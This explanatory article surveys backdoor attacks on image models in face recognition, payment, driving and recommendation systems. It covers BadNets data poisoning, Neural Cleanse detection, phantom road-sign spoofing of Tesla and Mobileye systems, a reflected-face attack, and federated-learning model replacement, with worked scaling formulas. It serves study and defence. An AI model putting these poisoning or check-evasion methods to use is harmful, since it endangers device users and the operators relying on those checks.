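# Backdoor attacks on face recognition, payment, driving and recommendation systems

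## What a backdoor is and where connected devices use AI

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a mark the attacker has chosen, called the trigger, the model gives the output the attacker wants. The trigger may be a few altered pixels, a word, a pair of glasses or a sticker on a road sign. Some papers call a backdoor a trojan.

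Research on backdoors in deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most image and speech recognition, began in 2017. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) report in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that in 2019 the US Army Research Office and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a project called TrojAI to develop ways of detecting backdoors. Most known attacks involve images, so they are directly relevant to cameras, phones, payment terminals and cars. Such machines make up the artificial intelligence of things (AIoT), connected devices that make decisions using AI models on the device or in the cloud.

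### From sensor to action

*Security and Privacy Challenges, Solutions, and Performance Evaluation in AIoT-Enabled Smart Societies* (Khan, Mazhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIoT system as a stack of layers: sensing, network, computation at or near the device, cloud, and the application that decides and acts. For example, a camera at an office door records a frame. A small model on the device finds the face and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. The device sends the embedding over the network to a server, which compares it with the embeddings stored at enrolment, when each employee registered a face. If one of them is close enough, the server signals the lock to open.

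Designs differ in how much of the computation runs on the device. Siam, Ahn and colleagues (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence of Things* that running the model on the device matters most when delay is harmful or the connection may fail, but devices have limited computing power, memory and battery life. Some systems therefore send the whole picture to a larger model in the cloud, while others do everything on the device. The choice affects what a backdoor can do. In the door example, the server receives only the embedding, not the picture, so a false embedding from the device model can unlock the door unless another check catches it.

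A face recognition model determines whether two faces belong to the same person. According to *DeepPayload* (2021), a study of backdoors in mobile apps, face authentication apps usually grant access if the embedding of the new picture matches the owner's. Many systems add a liveness check, which tests whether a real face is in front of the camera.

Payment systems use models to confirm that a face or voice belongs to the account holder and to score transactions for fraud. A high score blocks the transfer or sends it to a human. Some phone apps also use models to identify banknotes for visually impaired people. *DeepPayload* shows one such app with a backdoor that makes it identify a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

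In a car, the model finds and labels the signs, vehicles and people in each camera frame, and planning software uses the results to steer and brake. A recommendation model scores every item for every user, and the app lists the highest-scoring items first. An attacker who targets a recommendation model gains a place near the top of a list, without moving a physical part such as a lock or brake.

### The definition and its two measures

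Let f be the model, x an input and y the correct output for it. Write x + t for the same input carrying the trigger t, and y_t for the attacker's target. A backdoored model meets two conditions:

- f(x) = y for nearly every clean input x
- f(x + t) = y_t for nearly every input that carries the trigger

An honestly trained model meets the first condition but not the second. A stop sign with a yellow note stuck to it is still a stop sign, and such a model should label it as one.

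*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the two usual measures of a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, so that f(x) = y. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, so that f(x + t) = y_t. Attack success rate can overstate the backdoor's effect if the test includes images that already belong to the target class. For example, if a test set holds ten classes in equal numbers and the tester stamps the trigger on every image, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10%. Testers can correct for this by excluding images from the target class, or by also reporting the score of a model without a backdoor on the same stamped images.

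The target can be an output other than a label. For the face authentication apps in *DeepPayload*, it is the owner's embedding, which the attacker can compute from the app's model and a photograph of the owner. For a model that locates objects, the target can be an output that omits an object, as in the attacks that *BadDet+* (2026) describes. The target may also vary with the input, and some triggers work only on inputs of a particular class.

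A backdoor attack needs both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who lacks the computers to train a network and sends its design and the training data to an outside trainer. The trainer sends back the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Because the user does not fully trust the trainer, the user tests the network on held-back data and rejects it if accuracy falls below a threshold. A backdoored model with poor clean accuracy therefore never reaches a device. A model with a low attack success rate can pass the test, but its trigger will often fail when the attacker uses it, perhaps at a guarded door where a second attempt would attract notice.

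The user's test cannot show whether the model has a backdoor, because the held-back data contain no trigger. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell a backdoored model from a clean one by test accuracy alone.

To explain how one network can meet both conditions, Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side. One classifies the input, the other only looks for the trigger, and a last step swaps in the attacker's output when the trigger is present. A trainer who has to return a network of the user's own design cannot add a second one, but can look for weights that make the single network behave like the pair. Training on doctored data finds such weights.

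### BadNets, a worked example

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, where ordinary images are always dark. They randomly picked a fraction p of the training images, added a stamped copy of each to the training set, and gave the copies false labels. With p = 0.1, this adds 100 stamped copies for every 1,000 original images. In one version, they labelled every stamped digit as the next digit up, so a stamped 3 was labelled 4.

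This is data poisoning, which means changing the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights to make the outputs match the labels as closely as possible over the whole set. Because a plain 3 is labelled 3 but a 3 stamped with the bright pixel is labelled 4, and the pixel is the one feature that reliably separates them, the weights come to depend on it. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that had specialised in detecting the trigger.

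When the attack was designed to make the network read each stamped digit as the next one up, the network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. It failed to assign the attacker's label to 0.56% of stamped images. The attack still worked when stamped images made up 10% of the training data. Larger shares made the trigger more reliable but also increased errors on clean images, so an attacker has some reason to limit the share of stamped images.

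*BadNets* became well known for its experiment on road signs, a more realistic task than reading digits. It used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that finds each sign and classifies it as a stop, speed limit or warning sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. Gu and colleagues digitally pasted the trigger onto copies of training images, scaled it to the size of the sign, and relabeled the altered stop signs as speed limit signs. They do not report what share of the images they altered, so the 10% from the digit experiment cannot be assumed to apply here.

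| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stamped stop signs labelled as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the average accuracy on clean images as comparable to the baseline, which is true for the yellow square and flower triggers. With the bomb trigger, however, the error rate on clean speed-limit signs rises from 11.7% to 23.7%, so a user who checked the error rate for each class would have had good reason to reject that network.

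A second version of the attack indicates that the errors come almost entirely from the training, rather than from the sticker covering part of the sign. In this version, the false labels were random and the aim was only to make the network wrong. Stamping images with the yellow square lowered the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the sticker does some harm by itself. The backdoored network's accuracy on stamped images was 1.3%.

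Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger first added to images digitally can also work as a physical object, but a single photograph cannot establish a success rate, and the test did not involve a vehicle.

The last experiment tested whether the backdoor survives retraining. Gu and colleagues took a network with the random-label backdoor, kept its early layers and retrained the final ones on clean images of Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded a ready-made model might do. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on stamped ones, while a network derived from a clean original scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had survived but was much weaker. When Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that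 respond to the trigger before handing the network over, accuracy on stamped signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

### Attacks that resemble backdoors

Authors do not all use the word "backdoor" in the same way. The 2022 survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* distinguishes poisoning from backdoors, then groups both under AI backdoor attacks. This is one way a case without a trigger can come to be called a backdoor. Four related concepts in particular need to be distinguished from backdoors, and a single question is usually enough for each.

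The attack closest to a backdoor is the adversarial example, an input crafted to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. If the same input would fool a cleanly trained copy of the model, there is no need to suppose a backdoor. Stop signs provide examples of both attacks. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work by Evtimov and colleagues, who searched for sticker patterns that a clean network would misread. With a backdoor, the attacker can pick any sticker, because the model is trained to respond to it. The universal adversarial patch is harder to distinguish from a backdoor because a single pattern fools a clean model on many different inputs, much as a trigger does. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor. However, the attacker has to compute the patch from the model and cannot choose its appearance freely, and the patch usually succeeds less often than a trigger.

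Some data poisoning only lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that routine monitoring of accuracy usually reveals it. A backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs. NIST also lists targeted poisoning, which changes the output for a few inputs that the attacker selected during training. It is stealthier than availability poisoning, but it is not a backdoor in the sense used here because it gives the attacker no trigger to apply to new inputs.

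Spoofing means showing a sensor a photo, a mask or a screen in place of the real thing. It works when the fake looks like something the model is supposed to accept. A good photograph of the account holder can fool a sound face matcher, and the remedy is a better liveness check. NIST reports that ID.me, an identity verification service used by US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. None of these methods requires a tampered model, and neither does projecting an image of a road sign in front of a car. A backdoor trigger does not need to resemble what the model is supposed to accept. In an example from Gao and colleagues, anyone who wears a certain pair of black-framed glasses is recognized as the administrator.

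The fourth related problem is malicious program code. A backdoor remains when an engineer copies only the model to a clean device. If a line in the door controller's software opens the lock at a secret command, that behaviour is not copied with the model, and the fault is ordinary malware. Code can still be used to plant a true backdoor. Gao and colleagues describe attackers who tamper with the software libraries that developers use for training. Even if the developer's data is clean, the trained weights contain the backdoor, and any copy of the model will have it.

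NIST adds that backdoors are the only attacks in its taxonomy that require control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use. This requirement is not strict, because an attacker can also alter the weights directly, for instance through the updates that devices send to a server in federated learning. But the attacker still has to act twice, first on the model and later on an input. For a camera or a car, the second step takes place in the street or at the door, under whatever light and from whatever angle the sensor has. Experiments differ most in what they prove about this step.

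### Four kinds of evidence

In a dataset test, researchers use software to add the trigger to stored data, run thousands of inputs through the model and count the results. This gives precise rates and fair comparisons, and it can show that a model of a given design is able to hold a backdoor without losing accuracy, but not that a camera would ever record the trigger in that form. *CIS-BA* (2025), on object detection, points out that digital triggers require someone to edit the image, which an attacker standing in front of a live camera cannot do. *BadDet+* cites 2024 work by Doan and colleagues, who found that attacks trained with synthetic triggers carried over poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs, and who added photographs of real triggers to the training data to narrow the gap. The gap is smaller for fraud detectors and recommendation models because their inputs are already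 digital records, though it remains an open question whether an outsider could create those records.

In a physical test, researchers put a real object or real light in front of a real sensor that feeds a research model. They have tried stickers, traffic cones and footballs as triggers, according to *FIGhost* (2025), a study of fluorescent ink on traffic signs. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of models that link images and text, includes a fairly thorough physical test. The researchers printed the triggers as stickers and put them on more than ten kinds of object, from apples to laundry detergent. They varied the angle, distance and lighting, bent and rotated the stickers, and partly covered some of them. They photographed everything with two models of phone and did not tune the digitally trained models any further.

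Reviews differ in emphasis on how reliable physical triggers are. Gao and colleagues consider them more robust to viewpoint and lighting than adversarial examples, because the attacker can pick the most convenient trigger and so controls how the physical scene becomes a working input. Abbasi and colleagues, drawing on later experiments, stress that success is sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. These views are compatible, but the second matters more for estimating risk. *FIGhost* adds that a sticker left on a sign affects every target that passes, so the attacker cannot easily choose when the attack happens. A research model is also only part of a device. The success rate on single photographs cannot be read as the rate for a whole approach, because a car records many frames as it nears a sign and may combine them.

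In a product test, researchers attack a commercial product or service, including whatever the manufacturer has built around the model, such as liveness checks, thresholds and limits on the number of attempts. The test can show that these do not stop the attack, and the result applies to the version tested. If the researchers planted the backdoor in their own copy of an app, they have shown what a backdoor in that app would do, but not how a criminal would get one onto other people's phones.

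Incidents, meaning attacks by real attackers, show that someone has both the means and the motive to attack, which experiments cannot show. They are an unreliable measure of success rates because victims may not notice or report an attack, and some figures, such as ID.me's, count attempts rather than successes. Backdoors make the record even harder to interpret because they have no visible effect until someone presents the trigger. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over training, but it lists several documented cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, large-scale attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and misleading malware samples submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders sent them, and NIST does not describe a trigger in any of these cases.

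## Two often-cited papers: Wang et al. 2019 and Nassi et al. 2020

Discussions of backdoors in face recognition and driving often cite Wang et al. 2019 and Nassi et al. 2020. Wang et al. 2019 is about finding and removing backdoors. Nassi et al. 2020 is about cars that react to pictures of road signs and people, and involves no backdoor.

"Wang et al. 2019" most likely means *Neural Cleanse*, by Bolun Wang and colleagues, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Other papers from 2019 share the abbreviation, so readers should check the title in the reference list.

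### How Neural Cleanse searches for a backdoor

Like *BadNets*, Wang and colleagues assume that the user has received a finished model from someone else. The user has some correctly labelled images and enough computing power to run experiments, but does not know the trigger or the target label.

Neural Cleanse measures, for each label, the smallest change that makes a model assign that label to every image. It then checks whether one label needs far less change than the rest, which suggests a backdoor. For example, an attacker would have to paint over a large part of each photograph to make a clean face recognition model label them all as one particular employee, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor for that employee.

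The change consists of a pattern and a mask. The pattern Δ is a picture of the same size as the input and holds the colours of the candidate trigger. The mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, which sets how far the pattern covers the original image x. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where the multiplication works pixel by pixel. A pixel with brightness 40, a mask value of 0.25 and a pattern brightness of 200 becomes 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 200 = 80. With a mask value of 0 the pixel stays as it was, and with a value of 1 the pattern replaces it.

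For a candidate label y_t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that solve

min over m, Δ of: ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|, for clean images x

Here f is the model, and the loss ℓ is large when the model's output is far from y_t. The term |m| is the sum of all mask values, so a solid square of 4 × 4 pixels counts as 16. Minimizing the first term makes the trigger work, minimizing the second keeps it small, and λ sets the balance between them. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger still sent more than 99% of the clean images to y_t. Like training, the search makes many small corrections, but to the mask and pattern instead of the model's weights. The mask can take values between 0 and 1 because a mask of only zeros and ones could not change in small steps.

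The search yields one mask size s for each label. Neural Cleanse then takes the median M of these sizes and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances |s − M|. The outlier score of a label, which Wang and colleagues call its anomaly index, is

|s − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. The program flags a label if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

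In an invented example, a model recognizes seven traffic signs, and their masks have sizes 47, 50, 52, 55, 60, 70 and 14. The median is 52. The distances from it are 5, 2, 0, 3, 8, 18 and 38, and their median is 5, so the divisor is 1.4826 × 5 = 7.41. The label with mask size 14 scores 38 / 7.41 = 5.1, and the program flags it as a likely backdoor target. The label with mask size 70 scores 2.4, which is also above the threshold, but the program ignores it because a large mask only means that the label is hard to reach.

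### Results on faces and traffic signs

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They planted four of the backdoors with the *BadNets* method, in models for handwritten digits, German traffic signs and two face datasets, YouTube Face and PubFig. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition models from earlier research by Liu and colleagues, whose Trojan Attack designs a trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons in the network. Those triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image.

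All six backdoored models had a label that scored above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. The method also flagged some labels that had no backdoor. In the YouTube Face model, which recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the attacker's target and 23 others. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because repairing the extra labels lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable for a user who only wants a safe model, but an investigator trying to find out whom the attacker meant to impersonate would still have 24 candidates.

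The most effective repair was to retrain the model using the trigger that the search had recovered. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training images (all of them for PubFig, which is small), added the recovered trigger to a fifth of that sample, kept the correct labels and trained for one pass. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. They then measured how well the attack still worked with the attacker's original trigger.

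| Model | Labels | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.40% | 0.14% | 96.51% | 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 97.20% | 6.70% | 97.50% | 97.90% |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 97.03% | 6.09% | 95.69% | 97.38% |
| Trojan square, faces | 2,622 | 99.90% | 3.70% | 70.80% | 79.20% |
| Trojan watermark, faces | 2,622 | 97.60% | 0.00% | 71.40% | 78.80% |

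The traffic sign model had the largest drop in accuracy, 3.6 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues retrained it on clean images alone, the attack still succeeded 95.69% of the time, so repairing the BadNets models depends on using the recovered trigger. The two Trojan models were much easier to repair, with clean images alone reducing the attack's success rate to 10.91% and 0%.

The recovered trigger is not always the one the attacker used. For traffic signs it was nearly the same, with a mask size of 14.71 against 16 for the original, and it was in the same corner. For the Trojan square it was less than a tenth of the original's size and in a different part of the image. This difference matters for another repair that Wang and colleagues tried, which needs less computation and switches off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. Switching off 30% of the neurons in one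 layer of the Trojan square model cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, which would have made the model seem nearly safe to a user who tested only that trigger, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that most labels have no backdoor and that the trigger works on every kind of input. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions fail:

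- Large triggers escape detection. In the traffic sign model, a square larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image no longer stood out. In the YouTube Face model, the method still found triggers that covered up to 39% of the image, because with more labels an honest label takes a larger mask to reach.
- Many backdoors hide one another. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs were targets, the outlier score could no longer separate them from the rest, although the search still recovered the correct triggers.
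- If several triggers lead to the same label, one run finds only one of them. With nine triggers for one traffic sign, three rounds of detection and repair brought them all below 5%.
- A trigger that works only on one class of input requires a search over every pair of labels. Wang and colleagues tried this successfully, but only on digits and for a single pair.

The full search on the YouTube Face model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and a shortcut that drops unlikely labels early cut this to 1.3 hours. The check is therefore practical for a developer to run before release, but not on a door camera. All the triggers were digital, so the paper doesn't show how well the method works against physical ones such as a pair of glasses. Writers can fairly cite *Neural Cleanse* for an early general method of detecting and repairing backdoors in image classifiers, and for evidence from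 dataset tests that it works against small triggers. The paper contains no attack on a deployed face recognition system or car.

### Phantom signs and pedestrians

*Phantom of the ADAS* by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) is about phantoms and does not involve backdoors. The paper uses "phantom" to mean a flat picture of an object, projected or shown on a screen, that an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats as the object itself. An ADAS warns a car's driver or takes over some of the steering and braking.

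The work grew out of a smaller study, *MobilBye* by Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019), which tested the Mobileye 630 PRO. This is a camera that drivers fit behind the windscreen, with a small display for warnings and speed limits. It does not control the car. The researchers projected speed limit signs onto a screen and drove a car towards it at about 25 km/h. The camera recognised signs in the wrong colours, but none in the seven wrong shapes tested, such as a triangle or a star. It also recognised some speed limits that do not exist, and displayed a sign for 69 as 60. A sign had to be visible for only 100 milliseconds to be recognised. In a final test, a drone carried the projector on a city street with a limit of 30 km/h, and the display showed 90.

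In 2020, Nassi and colleagues also tested a car that acts on what it detects, a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3. When they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road at night and drove the HW 2.5 car towards it with the cruise control at 18 miles per hour, the car braked to 14.

In the best-known test, described in *Demo* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues took a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube, made a stop sign appear in its upper left corner for 500 milliseconds, and played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. They used the television in place of a digital billboard because they did not want to hack one. A Tesla on Autopilot detected the sign and stopped in the road.

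The team showed the Tesla phantom stop signs for different lengths of time to find out how brief a phantom can be. According to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article that the researchers' university, Ben-Gurion, reposted, 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and 0.125 seconds fooled the Mobileye device. For the Tesla's stop at the billboard, the team's project page gives 125 milliseconds, but *Demo* gives 500. The 125 looks like a mix-up with the Mobileye figure, so 500 milliseconds is safer to quote.

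These tests used commercial systems on real roads, and the Tesla not only misread the image but braked. The results apply to the hardware and software of 2020, and the tests did not involve hacking a billboard. The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have shown that there was nothing solid ahead. Nassi and colleagues believe the car let the camera's detection override those sensors under a "better safe than sorry" policy.

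Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect at the self-driving car company Cruise, told WIRED that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, would have defeated the attack, and that most truly autonomous cars have it. Ben Nassi replied that a car that ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm will probably have some accidents. Miller's point limits the finding to cars that rely mainly on cameras, and the researchers didn't test any cars with lidar. There are many camera-reliant cars, though, and Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) note in *PaniCar* that manufacturers of semi-autonomous cars are increasingly leaving out radar and ultrasonic sensors.

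Nassi and colleagues informed both companies in a series of emails between May and October. According to Ben-Gurion University, Tesla replied that Autopilot is only for fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. The researchers objected that many drivers do not use it that way. Neither company answered WIRED's request for comment.

Nassi and colleagues also proposed GhostBusters, a detector that uses only the camera. When the car's software finds a sign, four small networks examine it. One checks whether a sign belongs in that place, another whether its surface looks like a sign or like bricks or leaves, a third whether it is unusually bright, and the last whether it has plausible depth. A fifth network combines their results. They report that GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real sign. The test images came from the team's drives at night past projected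 signs, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it would detect other kinds of phantom.

### Why a phantom is not a backdoor

The attack resembles a backdoor in that the car drives normally until a chosen picture appears, and then does what the attacker wants. The same picture also works in many settings. Wang et al. distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks partly by saying that an adversarial change works on only one image. By that criterion alone, a phantom stop sign would count as a trigger.

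Their other criterion, that someone has to put the backdoor into the model, rules out the attack by Nassi and colleagues, who did not touch the software of either product. Models trained without tampering have the same fault, which a backdoor would not explain. Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) show in *bAdvertisement* that standard open-source object detectors label people in printed advertisements as pedestrians and accept a grey projection as a traffic sign. According to the project page for *Phantom of the ADAS*, the models were never trained to tell real objects from fake ones, so the cause is a gap in the training data rather than something an attacker added.

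A phantom is therefore a form of spoofing. Training a car's model to respond to an arbitrary object, as other researchers have done with lane detectors, would create a true backdoor. The distinction also affects the defence, because Neural Cleanse looks for a label that is abnormally easy to reach, and a model that classifies a picture of a stop sign as a stop sign is behaving normally.

*Phantom of the ADAS* is therefore good evidence that brief images could make two commercial driver-assistance systems react to objects that were not there, but citing it as evidence of a backdoor in a car is a mistake.

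### Printed advertisements, emergency lights and reflected faces

In 2022, *bAdvertisement* tested the phantom attack with a printed advertisement instead of a screen. The researchers took a lottery advertisement with winning numbers in circles, changed a 35 to a 30, printed it and fixed it to the back of a car to imitate a bus. A second car with a Mobileye 630 PRO followed in a closed car park, and its display showed a speed limit of 30 km/h. It also showed 50 km/h, because of a number in the original advertisement that the researchers had not changed. The only effect was a false notification, although the paper discusses cars slowing down and speeding up.

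*bAdvertisement* calls this a supply chain attack, a term that *BadNets* also uses for backdoors, which can cause confusion. In *bAdvertisement*, the attacker would break into a computer at the printing house and alter the advertisement. This compromises the poster's supply chain and does not change the model in the car.

*PaniCar* covers the opposite error, in which a detector misses a real car. Feldman and colleagues wanted to know why Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented crashes. They used the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems to film a car with flashing emergency lights, then ran four open-source detectors on the footage. The detectors recognised the car with a stable confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off. With the lights on, the confidence of three detectors fluctuated and sometimes fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames from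 a Tesla Model 3, it dropped from 0.98 to 0.03. The effect appeared mainly in the dark.

The test was physical, but it used research detectors rather than the manufacturers' own. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the effect they describe may not have caused the Tesla crashes. The US road safety regulator NHTSA told them it knew of some systems that had "not responded appropriately" to emergency lights. Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme does not cover adversarial changes to the environment. An attacker could use such lights on purpose, but the fault can also occur without an attacker and does not depend on a backdoor.

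The idea has since reached face recognition. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, cite the phantom work as a parallel and adapt a stage illusion from the nineteenth century. They place a pane of glass at 45 degrees between the camera and a face, with a tablet lying flat below it that shows the face of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. The camera sees one face through the glass and the other reflected in it. If R is the share of light that the glass reflects, the camera records

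captured image = (1 − R) × real face + R × reflected face

The glass used had a reflectance R of about 9%, so the attacker controls the mixture mainly through the tablet's brightness. The reflection has to be strong enough for a false match but faint enough to get past the liveness check.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that the attack fooled all five open-source face matchers they tested, though at varying rates, and also got past liveness checks. However, the "real" faces were pictures on a laptop screen. They expect the same result with living people, but a person moves and has depth, and they did not use a camera that measures depth with structured light. They also did not test any commercial products. They ran the matchers as published, so this attack is also spoofing.

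## How a backdoor gets into a connected device

Planting a backdoor means changing the model, whereas spoofing leaves it unchanged. Before a device can use a model, engineers gather data, train the model or hire someone to train it, convert it to a smaller format and send it to the device, which loads it into memory. In federated learning, the devices also help train the model. Each of these steps is open to a different attacker. Someone with access to a face recognition system can also tamper with the database of registered faces without changing the model.

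### Data, outsourced training and downloaded models

Data poisoning requires the least access, because the attacker only has to get some examples into the training set. A company that takes pictures from the web or buys them from a supplier cannot vouch for each one. If a maker of doorbell cameras retrains its model on customers' footage, anyone who buys a camera can add poisoned examples.

A backdoor can require very few poisoned samples. *Edge Intelligence* (2020), a survey of AI on and near devices, cites an experiment in which 5 among 600,000 were enough. Researchers usually poison a larger share. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Ma, Qiu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data in most of their tests, or 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

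A person checking the data would notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. However, Ma and colleagues point out that some attacks use poisoned images whose labels look correct, so this check does not catch them. For these attacks, the attacker usually needs to know the model's design, which an anonymous contributor may not know.

In the *BadNets* scenario, an outside trainer controls the whole training process. Malicious code in a training library can have a similar effect even if the trainer is honest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, mention earlier attacks that hid such code in the loss function or in dropout, a routine training step that switches off random neurons. Training in-house with verified software prevents both attacks. A customer who cannot do that has to search the returned model for a backdoor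 with a method such as Neural Cleanse, which has limits.

Publishing a backdoored model for others to download is easier still, but the attacker cannot control who uses it or on what device. Many users retrain the model for their own task, which may weaken the backdoor without removing it, as the Swedish road sign experiment in *BadNets* showed. Ma and colleagues describe an attack in which the published model contains only part of a backdoor and the user's own retraining completes it. A search of the downloaded file could therefore miss the backdoor. This attack requires some knowledge of the user's task, especially which label to target.

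### Federated learning and model replacement

In federated learning, the server sends the current model to many devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results into a new model. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) lists sensors, institutions and vehicles among the possible participants. The raw data never leave the device, which protects the owner's privacy but also prevents the server from checking them. Anyone who controls a participating device can train on poisoned data or return whatever weights they like.

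Averaging offers some protection. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) explains that when attackers are few, the honest updates dilute the backdoor, and it soon disappears from the shared model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, introduced model replacement, in which the attacker scales up its update to offset the averaging.

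Let G be the current shared model, m the number of devices in a round and L_i the model that device i returns. If the server gives every device equal weight, the new model is

G′ = G + (1/m) · Σ (L_i − G)

The attacker controls device a and wants G′ to equal X, a model with a backdoor. Setting G′ = X and solving for the attacker's own contribution gives

L_a = m · (X − G) + G − Σ (L_i − G), where the sum covers the honest devices

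The attacker does not know the last sum. Near the end of training, though, honest devices barely change the model, and their changes partly cancel out. The attacker can therefore treat the sum as zero and return

L_a ≈ m · (X − G) + G

For example, a weight might be 0.50 at the start of a round with ten devices. The attacker wants it to be 0.80, and the nine honest devices return 0.50. If the attacker returns 0.80, the average is (9 × 0.50 + 0.80) / 10 = 0.53, only a tenth of the way to the target. If the attacker instead scales the desired change of 0.30 by ten and returns 10 × 0.30 + 0.50 = 3.50, the average is (9 × 0.50 + 3.50) / 10 = 0.80. Doing this for every weight replaces the whole model in one round.

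Earlier in training, the honest devices might all return 0.60, and the same scaled update would give 0.89 instead of 0.80, so the attack works best when training is nearly finished. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* gives the scaling factor as n/η, where n is the number of participants and η sets how far the server moves the model each round. For a plain average, this equals m. A smaller factor does not fully replace the model but can still produce a reliable backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) found that the honest changes did not cancel out in its experiments, so it used factors between 1 and the number of devices. The factor had to be larger when the devices' data were more alike.

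Model replacement can fail if the server limits how much each device changes the model. In the example, the attacker changes the weight by 3.00, while the honest devices don't change it. If the server limited each device's change to 0.10, the new average would be 0.51 and the attack would fail.

*Curse or Redemption?* (2021) gives further reason to doubt that scaling helps much. Scaling the malicious weights by 5 or 10 made its attacks only slightly more successful and lowered the model's accuracy. The paper also argues that privacy protections make scaling difficult in practice, citing work on differential privacy and secure aggregation. The argument is stronger for differential privacy, which caps the size of each contribution and adds noise. Secure aggregation shows the server only the combined update, so it may help an attacker hide an oversized contribution.

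Model replacement can also remove a model's defenses against adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) uses it to swap a hardened model for an unhardened one. The new model is vulnerable to adversarial examples in general and has no secret trigger, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense, despite the paper's title.

### How many devices the attacker needs

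Scaling lets one device take over a round, but only if the server selects it. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of a million phones, and the server picks 100 at random for each round. Only about one round in ten would include any of the attacker's phones, and the honest updates in between would gradually erase the backdoor. If the server also limits the size of updates, the attacker needs many more phones. Controlling a quarter of the participants would take 250,000.

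Laboratory experiments often assume a share of malicious devices of this size. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) simulated eight devices, two of them malicious, and had all eight take part in every round. This setup might represent a few companies training a model together, but it represents a large fleet of phones poorly.

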